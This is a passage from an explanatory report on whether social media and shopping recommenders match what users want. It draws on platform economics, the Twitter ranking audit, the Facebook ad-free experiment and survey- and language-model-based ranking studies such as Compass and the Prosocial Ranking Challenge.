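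These results depend on how the platform earns its money. If the commission in the example were more than $10, the shop would earn the most by always recommending the right product, because it would lose more from each missed sale than it could gain from the auction. *Separating Advertising and Marketplace Functions of E-commerce Platforms* (2025) describes the same tension, with better targeting raising commission income by weakening price competition between sellers, but reducing advertising income because sellers compete less for prominent positions.

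Some advertising platforms may even want to match consumers with products perfectly. In *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (2023), Bergemann and Bonatti model a platform that shows each consumer an advertisement from their favourite seller. As the platform grows to include nearly all consumers, the advertised seller can capture the full value of the match, so sellers gain more from better matches and the platform has a strong incentive to provide them. Market power can therefore hurt consumers through prices even when the recommendations are excellent.

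Conversely, a poor match does not prove that a platform is exploiting anyone. *How to Mismatch Consumers* (2026) explains that a benevolent platform might also restrict which products people can see, because sellers may compete harder on price if shoppers do not always go to their favourite. In *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, Yu (2024) estimated from Amazon data that removing sponsored products would benefit shoppers if Amazon kept its commission the same, but harm them if Amazon changed the commission in its own interest.

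### A job site with simple technology

In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith gives an engineer's version of the argument based on who pays. About twelve years earlier, he had built a job site's recommendation system. It found people who had looked at the same jobs as the user and suggested other jobs they had viewed. The method was old and simple even then, but the page drew a lot of traffic.

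Griffith thinks the job site's matching worked because employers paid for the listings. They wanted suitable candidates who would stay, job seekers wanted suitable jobs, and the site's operators wanted employers to see that it produced good matches. He thinks almost any reasonable method would have worked. He was responding to Forethought's sketch of a better recommender, which he considers technically sound but too vague about who would have an incentive to run it.

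This is one engineer's recollection, and he cites traffic as evidence of success, not the number of people who found good jobs. Recommending jobs may also be easier than recommending videos. People rarely browse vacancies on impulse and regret it later, so their clicks are probably a better guide to what they want. That, as well as the incentives, might explain why the simple method worked.

Everyone wanted good matches, but the site also earned more when people looked for them on its paid search page. The recommendation page earned no money, and for a while it drew so many visitors away from the search page that it cost the company thousands of dollars a day.

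It also isn't enough for the user to be the one who pays. Griffith's other example is a dating app that charges a monthly subscription. If it finds someone a partner in three weeks, it earns three weeks' fees, while an app that keeps suggesting people who are almost right may earn fees for years. Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, models a monopoly platform and shows that more data about its users allows it to lower the quality of matches deliberately, so that people search for longer. An app that charged a single fee for a successful match would have a very different incentive.

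### When the need to keep users protects them

The main objection to this argument is that a company that treats its users badly will lose them. FREE Policy Briefs' *Optimal Recommendation System with Competing Sellers* (2021) explains that a marketplace that earns commission may be tempted to recommend expensive sellers, but high prices can drive away the customers its future income depends on. Advertising can also give a platform a reason to keep its users satisfied. In *why do all recommendations suck?*, the blogger auren credits advertising for the quality of YouTube's recommendations, because YouTube can show more advertisements to people who find more to watch.

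The models include this restraint. In Janssen and colleagues' model, shoppers must find it worthwhile to take part. *Optimal Recommendation Mechanisms* (Lee, 2026) considers a company that sells recommendations to sellers and finds that the recommendations must remain informative enough for consumers to follow them. But a company can keep its users without giving them the best service it can.

Suppose the shopper in the two-product example would leave the shop if its recommendations were right less than 75% of the time. The shop would then make them right exactly 75% of the time and earn $4 instead of $6. It would improve them further only if the shopper had a better alternative, such as a rival whose recommendations were always right.

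That rival could have the same business model. If shoppers could see how accurate each shop was and switch freely, two identical shops would keep outdoing each other until both were always right, since even then each sale would bring in $2. This is a problem for Cooper and Arnao's claim about rivals with the same incentives, because a shared business model does not by itself explain why better designs go unused. The explanation also requires lock-in, or users who cannot tell which platform serves them better. Whether large platforms are shielded from competition is disputed, including in court.

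Acemoglu and colleagues' naive users are a case of the second kind. The platform keeps them satisfied by their own estimate, as it must, but that estimate is wrong. The reply is much stronger for sophisticated users, who recognize a bad deal and refuse it. Even then, as in the two-selves model, the threat of leaving only stops a platform from making visits worse than staying away.

The problem could ease over time because people learn from disappointment. In an extension of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a naive user becomes sophisticated after a promising advertisement leads to a useless purchase. Heavy advertising then reduces the platform's future income, since users learn to see through advertisements sooner. A platform that cares about later profits will therefore rely on advertising in fewer cases.

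This restraint is weak if new users constantly replace old ones. Acemoglu and colleagues think high turnover is realistic, and cite figures showing that only about 5–8% of people who install an app are still active a month later. But those figures cover many kinds of apps, including games and news. People who have used Facebook or YouTube for ten years have had much longer to learn, so the prospect of losing them should restrain those companies more than the maker of a game that most players delete within weeks.

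## How large the mismatch is

Meta responds to complaints about its feeds by saying that people keep using them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made this argument to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, in a case that a 20-year-old user had brought against Meta and other platforms. He called it a "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable (Education Week, 2026). According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*, he distinguished this assumption from a target, saying that Meta once gave its teams goals for the time people spent but later had them focus on usefulness.

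Mashable's *Zuckerberg testifies in front of jury during social media addiction trial* (2026) quotes a more careful version. Zuckerberg accepted that something bad for people might keep them on Instagram longer for a while, but said that "if they're not happy with it, they're not going to use it over time". On this account, a few weeks of longer sessions are weak evidence that people are happy with Instagram, and staying in the long run is better evidence. In the two-selves model, however, people leave only once visits are worse for them than staying away.

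In 2022 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told a critic that Instagram studies both how people use the app and what they say about it, and that things "can get tricky when those two are in tension" (Fortune, 2022). But he says the two agree about feeds limited to accounts people follow. In 2024 he said that people in tests of such a feed used Instagram less and less and reported being less happy with it, according to Social Media Today. In September 2026 he said that engagement could fall by half without the ranking system, and that satisfaction dropped sharply. The Next Web's *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* objects that he gave no figures for regret or for how people felt afterwards.

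The objection matters because a single satisfaction score does not separate different complaints about feeds. People may dislike particular posts, regret the time they spent, or resent the advertisements.

### Posts people say they do not want

The most direct test of whether people want the posts a ranking system picks comes from Twitter in February 2023. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Both sets excluded advertisements. Participants then answered questions about all of these posts, mixed in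 random order. More than half took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

For each post, participants said whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

| Answer | Following feed, all posts | Ranked feed, all posts | Following feed, political posts | Ranked feed, political posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
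| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

About one post in eight was unwanted in each feed. The ranked feed did slightly better because it replaced some posts that people were indifferent to with posts they wanted. This gives Mosseri's claim some independent support, though the study covered another platform and found a much smaller difference than he describes. Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, but Milli and colleagues found hardly any increase in how much people said they wanted the posts.

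The ranking did better overall than the following feed, which shows the newest posts, but it did worse on political posts. The loss there was 0.18 standard deviations, three times the overall gain. Both feeds contained similar numbers of political posts, so the ranking must have done somewhat better than the following feed on everything else.

Participants judged that 62% of the political posts Twitter's ranking selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the following feed, and that 44% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 37%. They also felt worse about that side after reading the ranked posts. Readers reported that the ranked feed as a whole made them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because they thought a company would select for whatever brings people back.

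The researchers then simulated a feed built from the participants' own answers. They gave each post 1 point for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for a "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring posts from the roughly twenty that each person had rated, breaking ties at random. People wanted nearly two-thirds of the posts they rated, so a typical participant's twenty would have included enough wanted posts to fill all ten places. Twitter could therefore have removed much of the mismatch without any new posts if it had known the answers, but it would have had to ask about every post.

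Compared with Twitter's ranking, the simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan hostility. The drawback was that nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. The feed people had in effect asked for still contained about as many attacks on the other side.

A small change removed most of this drawback. When several posts had the same score, the researchers chose those without hostility to the other side instead of choosing at random. The resulting feed had much less hostility and did not increase readers' exposure to their own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible answers, so a platform could often apply such a rule without overriding anyone's stated wishes.

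The results may not hold for all Twitter users. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated twenty posts one at a time, which is different from scrolling past them. X has since changed its ranking formula, so the percentages describe an older system. The audit also compared feeds at a single moment. Over several years, ranking influences which accounts people follow and what those accounts post, so it also affects the following feed.

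The ranking may also not have been based purely on predicted engagement. Posts by Elon Musk, who already owned Twitter, appeared 151 times in the following feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, where they made up about 8% of all posts. That is an increase of 1,236, while the next largest increase for any account was 144. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied. Milli and colleagues think their data point to an abnormally large boost. If they are right, some of the mismatch in these feeds was caused by neither advertising nor the difficulty of working out what users want.

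### How users explain it

In late 2024, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked young Americans why they engage with posts they say they do not want. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted to see similar posts in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with a kind of low-quality news but then gave it one coin or none.

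The 20 people interviewed were all chosen because they showed such a gap, so the study cannot show how common it is. The definition is also broad, because "low quality" mostly depended on outside ratings of the source, and someone might react to a dubious post to argue with it. As a group, the 20 gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but engaged with them no more than with low-quality ones.

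Participants gave two kinds of explanation. One had liked a single conspiracy post and then received many more, which suggests that the platform had misread the like. Another complained that "the platform pushes popular stuff that isn't necessarily what I want", and some suspected that advertising affected their feeds. Kim and colleagues connect this to the difference between doubting an algorithm's competence and doubting its motives. That resembles the difference between a platform not knowing what users want and choosing not to show it, although users see only the results and have to guess at the cause. The participants who were happiest with their feeds tended to think that they controlled them.

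In the interviews, each participant arranged a feed from 15 posts for a fictional person of about their own age. These feeds favoured more trustworthy sources than a feed that ranked the same posts by total engagement, and they resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than random arrangements did. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference from a real platform, which would predict each user's reactions instead of showing everyone the most popular posts.

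These hand-made feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement-ranked one, whereas the feeds built from stated preferences in the Twitter audit removed posts from the other political side. Kim and colleagues take their result as a sign that following stated preferences need not create echo chambers. The audit is better evidence because its participants judged posts for themselves. People who design a feed for a stranger may include opposing views that they would skip in their own, and Kim and colleagues had deliberately given their participants a balanced set of posts.

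### Time people would rather not have spent

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimated that 31% of social media use comes from self-control problems. By that estimate, someone who spends 100 minutes a day on social media would spend 69 if they had full self-control.

The estimate combines a randomized experiment with an economic model. In one part of the experiment, the researchers temporarily paid people to use social media less. Participants' use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that using social media today makes people want to use it more later. If use depended only on how much people enjoyed social media that day, it should have returned to its old level as soon as the payments ended.

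People might form a habit knowingly and be glad of it, so a habit alone is not a mistake. The evidence of a self-control problem comes from another part of the experiment, in which people's use fell substantially when they could set limits on their own future screen time. Someone who expects to use the right amount anyway gains nothing from a limit, and it might get in the way.

The limits people set on their own use are a serious problem for the defence that continued use shows what people want, because setting a limit is also behaviour, not just a complaint. The same person tries to prevent the scrolling beforehand and then keeps scrolling in the evening. To treat only the scrolling as a revealed preference, Meta would have to explain why the limit does not count.

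The effect of the limits also does not directly measure the size of the problem. Allcott and colleagues found that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. People who do not foresee a problem will not set a limit against it, and those who do may set one that is too loose. The researchers therefore used a model to estimate how much people would use social media without these problems. The 31% is the difference between that estimate and actual use, so it depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the experiment.

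A June 2026 policy brief by the same researchers, also called *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), puts the share at about one-third. The brief relies on the experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. It also notes that many people report spending more time on social media than they would like.

Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" to mean a combination of habit and imperfect self-control, which many people have with snacks or television. Their estimate therefore does not depend on whether people can be clinically addicted to social media, an idea Mosseri rejected when he testified in February 2026, according to Ortutay (2026). A user could be far from any clinical diagnosis and still spend half an hour a day more than they would like.

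Social media may still make people better off overall, despite the 31%. In the earlier two-selves example, a user who looks at three items when two would have been best also wastes a third of the visit, but keeps three-quarters of the possible benefit. Zuckerberg could be right that people return because they get something valuable, even if much of the time they spend is a mistake by their own standards.

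The estimate also does not separate the causes of the excess use. Recommended videos may cause much of it, but so may messages from friends, notifications, or the ease of reaching for a phone when bored. A feed that contained only wanted posts might increase excess use, since it would be harder to put down. The unwanted posts in the Twitter audit and the unwanted time in this experiment therefore cannot be added together.

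### Advertisements

The best evidence on advertising comes from an experiment that Facebook began in 2013. The company randomly assigns 0.5% of its users to see no advertisements in their main feed for as long as they have an account. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to measure how much advertisements reduce what Facebook is worth to its users.

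In March and April 2022, researchers offered Facebook users in thirteen countries money to give up the site for a month. Each user was offered one of nine amounts between $5 and $100, chosen at random. Some of those who accepted would actually be paid if they stayed away, so users had a reason to answer honestly. 53,083 people answered.

No single answer reveals what Facebook is worth to a user, since someone who refuses $20 might want $25 or $500. But the share of refusals at each amount reveals the typical value. The researchers fitted a curve to these shares, separately for each group:

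log-odds of refusing = a + b × ln(offer)

The median value is the offer that half of users would refuse. There the log-odds are zero, so the offer equals e^(−a/b).

The median value was $31.95 a month for users without advertisements and $31.04 for users with them. The difference of about 90 cents is well within what chance could produce. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of advertisements runs from a $3.06 decrease in the median monthly value to a $1.25 increase. (The paper describes this interval as the value without advertisements minus the value with them, but the signs fit only the reverse.) Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no significant difference within any region, among light or heavy users, or among newer or older accounts.

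If a typical user could switch off the advertisements in their own feed and nothing else changed, Facebook would probably be worth at most about 10% more to them. This is much less than the way people talk about advertising would suggest. It is also less than the 35% loss in the worked example near the start, where an advertisement took the top place in the feed. But the two percentages have different bases, because the survey question covered "all the ways you use Facebook", which could include groups and contact with relatives. A small share of that total could be a larger share of what people get from the feed.

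The possible loss to users is also not trivial in money terms. Facebook earned an average of $3.18 a month per user worldwide in early 2022, and the experiment cannot rule out that advertisements cost the typical user nearly that much. In the United States and Canada, Facebook earned about $16 a month per user, so the cost to users would have to be much larger to match its revenue there.

A result near zero does not mean that people want the advertisements they see. Useful advertisements may make up for annoying ones, or the posts that replace advertisements may be no better. Participants did not say whether they wanted particular advertisements, so the experiment provides no share of unwanted advertisements to compare with the one in eight posts that were unwanted on Twitter. A median also reveals little about any minority who detest advertising.

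The experiment compared the normal number of advertisements with none. It did not test doubling the number, or choosing advertisements without personal data. It also could not test a Facebook without advertisements for anyone, which would need another source of income and might affect the prices and variety of products in shops. Because everyone else stayed on Facebook, the amounts people asked for may partly reflect the disadvantage of being the only person missing, as in the evidence on collective traps.

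Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, and another had worked there during the research. The researchers registered the survey's design in advance, but not the experiment's. Only about 3% of users without advertisements who saw the invitation completed the survey, and a smaller share of those with advertisements did. Weighting the answers to represent all users barely changed the results. The researchers found little sign that the people who hated advertisements most had already left Facebook, which would have kept them out of the survey. Accounts in both groups had a median age of more than eleven years, and those with advertisements were on average slightly older.

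In the same experiment, people who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, which complicates the defence from continued use. If people use something more when it is more valuable, this is evidence that advertisements make Facebook worse, while the amounts people asked for show no clear loss. The drop in time has several possible explanations, such as advertisements sending people to other sites, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trust the amounts more as a measure of welfare because the survey gave people a financial reason to answer honestly. That is reasonable, but it means setting aside time spent as a measure of value in a case where it would have counted against advertising.

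Purchases are no easier to interpret. Judge Boasberg, who rejected the US government's monopoly case against Meta in federal court in 2025, took the rising rate at which users buy from Meta's advertisers as a sign that the advertisements suit them better, according to *Meta wins monopoly trial, convinces judge that social networking is dead*. He gave little weight to surveys in which users' opinion of the apps had worsened, comparing them to judging the quality of Exxon Mobil's oil by asking people how they feel about the company. That is a fair objection to surveys about a company's reputation, but not to questions about particular posts, like those in the Twitter audit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that an advertisement that leads to a purchase may have saved someone a search or persuaded them to buy something they did not need. Acemoglu and colleagues' naive users would also buy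 more after seeing advertisements, and would put a high value on a platform whose advertisements were costing them money.

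## Whether existing methods can rank by what users want

In the Twitter audit, researchers could build a feed from people's own answers because they had asked about every post in it. Platforms cannot ask about every post, but they can ask about a tiny sample and predict the answers for the rest, as they already predict likes. Kuaishou and Meta do this in live products, and their tests show that it works, though most of the gains are small. Newer systems use language models to analyze posts or follow instructions in ordinary words. These could match feeds to people's wishes more closely, but much of the evidence comes from small studies.

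### From a few answers to a score for every video

A platform starts by asking randomly chosen users a short question about a video it has just recommended. The timing affects which videos the answers cover. Bakhshi and colleagues report that Meta's question about returning for similar posts could appear after any recommended video, even one the user had skipped. Kuaishou's question appears only after several seconds of viewing, so it misses videos that people skip immediately.

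People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them, so engineers weight the answers. If new users answer half as often as established ones, each answer from a new user can count twice. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted answers by age, region, and how long and how heavily people had used the platform.

The engineers then train a model to predict the survey answer from information the platform has about every user and video, such as the user's history, the video's topic and the predicted chance of a like. Meta's survey model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, is a small layer on top of the main ranking model and uses that model's predictions as inputs. It can estimate how any user would answer the survey about any video, although Meta has asked about almost none of these pairs.

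The estimate becomes one more term in the ranking formula:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action) + w × predicted probability of a good answer

Here w is the weight on the survey prediction. Three invented videos show what it does.

| Video | Score from engagement | Predicted chance of a good answer | Total if w = 0.1 | Total if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 0.50 | 30% | 0.53 | 0.65 |
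| Cooking lesson | 0.44 | 70% | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Celebrity clip | 0.40 | 55% | 0.455 | 0.675 |

When w is 0.1, the order is the same as without the survey. The cooking lesson overtakes the prank once w passes 0.15, and the celebrity clip overtakes it once w passes 0.4, which leaves the prank last. Changing w does not affect how accurate the predictions are, so a company could have a good survey model and still show people almost the same feed as before if it set w low.

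In their own test, Bakhshi and colleagues changed a video's score only when the model was fairly sure. A video received a fixed bonus if its predicted chance of a good answer was above 76%, and a penalty that grew as the chance fell below 38%. Of the three videos above, only the prank's score would have changed. They set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the bonuses would be correct, and the lower one so that about 60% of the penalties would be.

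Finally, the platform gives the new ranking to a random group of users and checks whether they come back more often and answer new surveys more favorably than everyone else.

### What platforms had learned by 2024

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms, several universities and a research institute. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts or videos.

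One platform reported that its predictions typically had a weak correlation, about 0.2, with users' actual answers. If half of all answers were good and the model predicted a good answer half the time, it would be right in 60% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But a recommender only has to pick a few posts from thousands, and even a weak signal helps with that. If predictions and answers both followed bell curves, the top 1% of posts by prediction would be about half a standard deviation better than the average post. The model's accuracy could vary between subjects, such as cats and politics, so a platform might need to collect extra answers where it did badly.

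The wording of the question made a large difference. Workshop participants often got different results when they asked people whether a post made them angry than when they asked whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, people rarely gave any answer except 4 or 5. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" set such a low bar that it barely separated good posts from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

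This gives Meta a possible technical reason, as well as a commercial one, for preferring its question about returning over the one about time well spent. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could also try out questions until it found an innocuous one that justified a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

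Platforms can also learn from the buttons people use to reject posts. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when it added a prediction of dislike to the ranking, its "worth your time" survey measure rose by 3.3%.

The workshop did not settle whether survey-based ranking made people come back. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but some of their other models did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

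### Tests on whole platforms

Kuaishou and Meta have since published such evidence.

| Test | Scale or length | What users told the platform | Return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Kuaishou | 5.1% of main traffic for 7 days | "Satisfied" answers up 0.5–0.9%, "dissatisfied" down 0.7–1.1% | 7-day retention measure up 0.04% |
| Meta, Facebook Reels | Over 10 million users | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.8% | Up |
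| Bakhshi and colleagues, a large social media platform | 14 days | "Not interested" down 2.6%, other negative feedback down 1.5% | Sessions per user up 0.03% |

In all three tests, users gave better feedback and came back slightly more, with about three extra visits for every 10,000. These companies had already spent years tuning their rankings, and Meta gave its survey predictions only a modest weight. The results therefore don't show how much a platform could achieve by giving survey answers a leading role.

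If a model learns from billions of clicks and a handful of survey answers together, the clicks swamp the answers. Li and colleagues solved this problem at Kuaishou by training a separate set of parameters on the answers alone. When the survey shows that a user preferred one video to another, a further training step pushes the main model towards the same preference. This step uses direct preference optimization, a method from chatbot training.

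Viewing time on Kuaishou also rose by about half a percent. Survey answers improved too, which suggests that people valued the videos more and didn't just find them harder to stop watching. However, each answer covers a single video rather than the whole visit.

Some engineers treat survey answers and engagement as interchangeable evidence of satisfaction. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) adds a correction for biased satisfaction data to Li and colleagues' method and to an older one. It tests both on a main feed, with 5% of traffic in each test group, and reports gains on "a comprehensive set of user satisfaction metrics". These metrics are retention, viewing time, views, likes, follows, shares and comments. Gains on them show that a survey-trained system increases engagement. Finding out whether it makes people more satisfied requires a separate check, such as collecting new survey answers,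 as Li and colleagues did.

### Taking requests in ordinary words

Users can say in a survey whether they liked a video, but they can't ask for something they have not yet seen. Language models make such requests possible. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) extends the usual ranking formula with a term that measures how well an item fits a user's written request. The user could ask for films with bad weather, or for no politics after 8 p.m., and the rest of the formula would account for tastes they had not mentioned.

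If a language model had to compare each request with every item, a platform with a billion posts would need a billion comparisons per request. Carroll and colleagues instead had a language model judge how well films fitted 220,000 simulated requests, then used its judgements to train two models that need much less computation. One turns a request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film. The system estimates the fit by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Since it can process all the films in advance, a new request needs only one run of a language model and some arithmetic.

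This makes it possible to search the whole stock, not just reorder a few dozen posts that an engagement-based system has already picked. Better software cannot help, however, when the stock contains too few matches. A request for films with a green ogre returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, people felt more in control and more satisfied than with ordinary filters, and engagement did not fall. But films are an easy case, because the catalogue changes slowly and there is plenty of information about each one.

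Two larger tests suggest that the idea can work in commercial products. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) describes a three-month experiment on the home page of a large Asian online shop, where users could type commands about what they wanted to see. The commands helped chronically dissatisfied users the least, and the paper concludes that solving their problems takes more than accurate recommendations.

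*Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a test that ran for several months on live traffic from adults in the United States and Canada. A language model wrote feedback buttons to suit what the user was looking at, and these drew 76% of all interactions, far more than the standard buttons beside them. The full system improved the feed. When the researchers added the new buttons without the software that acted on them, people clicked more, but the quality of the feed did not significantly improve. A platform therefore has to change its ranking in response to a complaint as well as understand it.

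### Compass: asking while people scroll

People can only make requests if they know what they want and remember to say so. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that prompts people while they watch Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed.

Users start by naming something they want to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts". A language model expands the name into a list of matching subjects. As the user scrolls, the extension compares each upcoming video with the list. When a match is uncertain, it prompts the user to confirm whether the video is what they meant, and updates the list with the answer. It also suggests new preferences. For example, it may suggest avoiding video games to someone who watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one. Users also get occasional summaries of what they have been watching, with a prompt to reconsider their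 preferences.

The extension then changes the feed in three ways:

- It removes videos that match something the user wants to avoid.
- If fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match something the user wants more of, it opens a background tab where it searches for, plays and likes suitable videos, so that YouTube's own system starts recommending them.
- If YouTube is slow to respond, it inserts suitable videos directly.

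Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, recruited through personal connections and word of mouth. Eight used the full version and seven used a simpler one. The simpler version also filtered out unwanted videos, but it adjusted YouTube's recommendations only once when a participant entered a new preference. After that, participants had to remember to update their preferences and restart the adjustment themselves. Everyone could do up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

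| Result | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos watched that matched a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Videos watched that matched an "avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Feeling of control over the feed (average rating) | 5.28 | 4.19 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for videos to avoid, which could easily be due to chance in such a small group. Compass users also rated their time as better spent and their scrolling as more purposeful, but these differences were not significant either. The feeds in both groups were about equally varied, and people found both versions easy to use.

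The groups differed in how often people changed their preferences, which is the best evidence that prompts help. The seven people with the simpler version made one change in total, and one of them forgot that the extension existed. People in the Compass group made most of their changes in the feed itself, without visiting the settings page.

It is less clear how much the prompts improved the feeds. Compass also adjusted YouTube's recommendations automatically, an average of 21.5 times per person compared with 5.9 in the other group, and inserted 107 videos. The study did not test the prompts and the extra automation separately. Compass feeds already matched people's preferences well in the first session and did not improve much afterwards, which suggests that the automation accounted for much of the benefit.

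The 49.3% figure also comes from a language-model classifier, not from people's ratings of the videos. The classifier compared the videos with what each person had written, using much the same method that Compass used to choose them. If both made the same mistake, a badly chosen video would count as a success. In a separate check, participants labelled 408 pairs of videos and preferences, and the classifier scored 0.675 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed matches and false ones. The true gap could therefore be smaller than the table suggests, though only large errors could account for the whole difference of 29 percentage points.

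Participants mostly asked for topics such as football, comedy or cars, and seldom mentioned the pace of the feed or compulsive use. Because the researchers set the length of the sessions, the study cannot show whether Compass would make people watch more or less. Still, three researchers with no access to YouTube's ranking system steered it from a browser, and YouTube could make the same changes without faking clicks.

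### Reranking real feeds for six months

The largest outside experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), had a different aim. It tested whether other ways of ranking posts could reduce hostility between Americans of different parties. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people randomly assigned to one of five new rankings, while a control group kept its normal feeds. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

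Each time someone loaded a feed, the extension sent the first 30 to 50 items to the researchers' server, where language-model classifiers rated them. Two of the five rankings moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a model predicted would interest both Republicans and Democrats. The fourth added news from reliable sources, and the fifth showed posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

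Across all five rankings, the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these rankings may have pushed out posts people valued from accounts they followed.

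The experiment shows that language models can reshape real feeds for thousands of people over several months. It also shows that a classifier can find exactly the posts its designers want without finding the ones users want, since the researchers chose the goals without input from users.

Other experiments leave that choice to the user. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built an extension that reorders X by any mixture of 78 values and studied it with groups of 12 and 257 people. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used 19 values from psychology, such as caring, achievement and novelty. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could often tell which version of their own X feed followed the values they had chosen. The resulting order had almost nothing in common with X's. But the more values people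 combined, the harder the result was to recognize, so users with a long list of settings may be unable to tell whether the software has done what they asked.

### What remains difficult

Computing time still limits how closely software can examine each post. Compass uses a video's title, description, tags and three still images, because analysing the whole video would take too long. This is usually enough to identify the subject, but it can miss the style or intention that makes one video about football better than another. Meta's research found that sound, production style and mood also affect whether a video suits someone. A platform can analyse each video once and reuse the result for every viewer, so computing time should be less of an obstacle for YouTube than for a browser extension.

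Missing survey answers are harder to deal with. Weighting can correct for differences a platform can see, such as age or how often people use the app, but not for annoyed users ignoring surveys more often than contented users of the same age and habits. Meta still lists bias in its surveys, and people with little recorded activity, among its unsolved problems.

People have a reason to manipulate any signal that affects ranking. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users sometimes block or report accounts strategically, so platforms limit the effect of those signals. Random surveys are harder to exploit because nobody can choose to receive one. But creators can still learn what the prediction model rewards, just as they learned to exploit engagement. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages for American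 identity groups. They mostly reposted material that had already done well. Creators can also manipulate systems that read titles and descriptions, because they write those themselves.

People's wishes also change. Some of the preferences in the Compass study were tied to events in users' lives, such as a trip to New York or a football tournament, and could be out of date within weeks. A system has to drop old preferences soon enough that it stops showing people restaurants in a city they have left, but not so soon that they have to repeat themselves. Kuaishou's model learns continuously from new answers, but it gets so few that it will often be late in adjusting to a change.

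Short trials can also be misleading about whether a change helps. Stray and colleagues estimate that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, but the Kuaishou test and the test by Bakhshi and colleagues lasted only one or two weeks. Facebook once removed several quality measures from some users' rankings, including the ones that limited clickbait. After a month, those users were more active than others by most measures, and a company that stopped the experiment then would have concluded that people wanted the clickbait. After two years, those users were less active than others.

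## What better matching costs a platform

Better matching can have the opposite effect from clickbait on Facebook. People may spend less time on the platform at first, but fewer of them leave. Whether a company gains or loses money depends on which effect is larger and how long it waits before judging the results.

### What a lost hour and a kept user are worth

Suppose a platform earns the same amount from every hour of use, and the same share of its users leaves each month. If 10% leave, a new user stays for 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 months on average. More generally,

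revenue per user = revenue per hour × monthly hours / monthly chance of leaving

At 90% monthly retention, a user stays for 10 months on average, so someone who uses the platform for 10 hours a month will spend an average of 100 hours there in total. If a better feed cuts monthly use by 10%, to 9 hours, and raises retention to 91%, the total is still 100 hours (9/0.09). The one-point rise in retention offsets the 10% cut in time because it also cuts monthly departures by 10%, from 10% of users to 9%.

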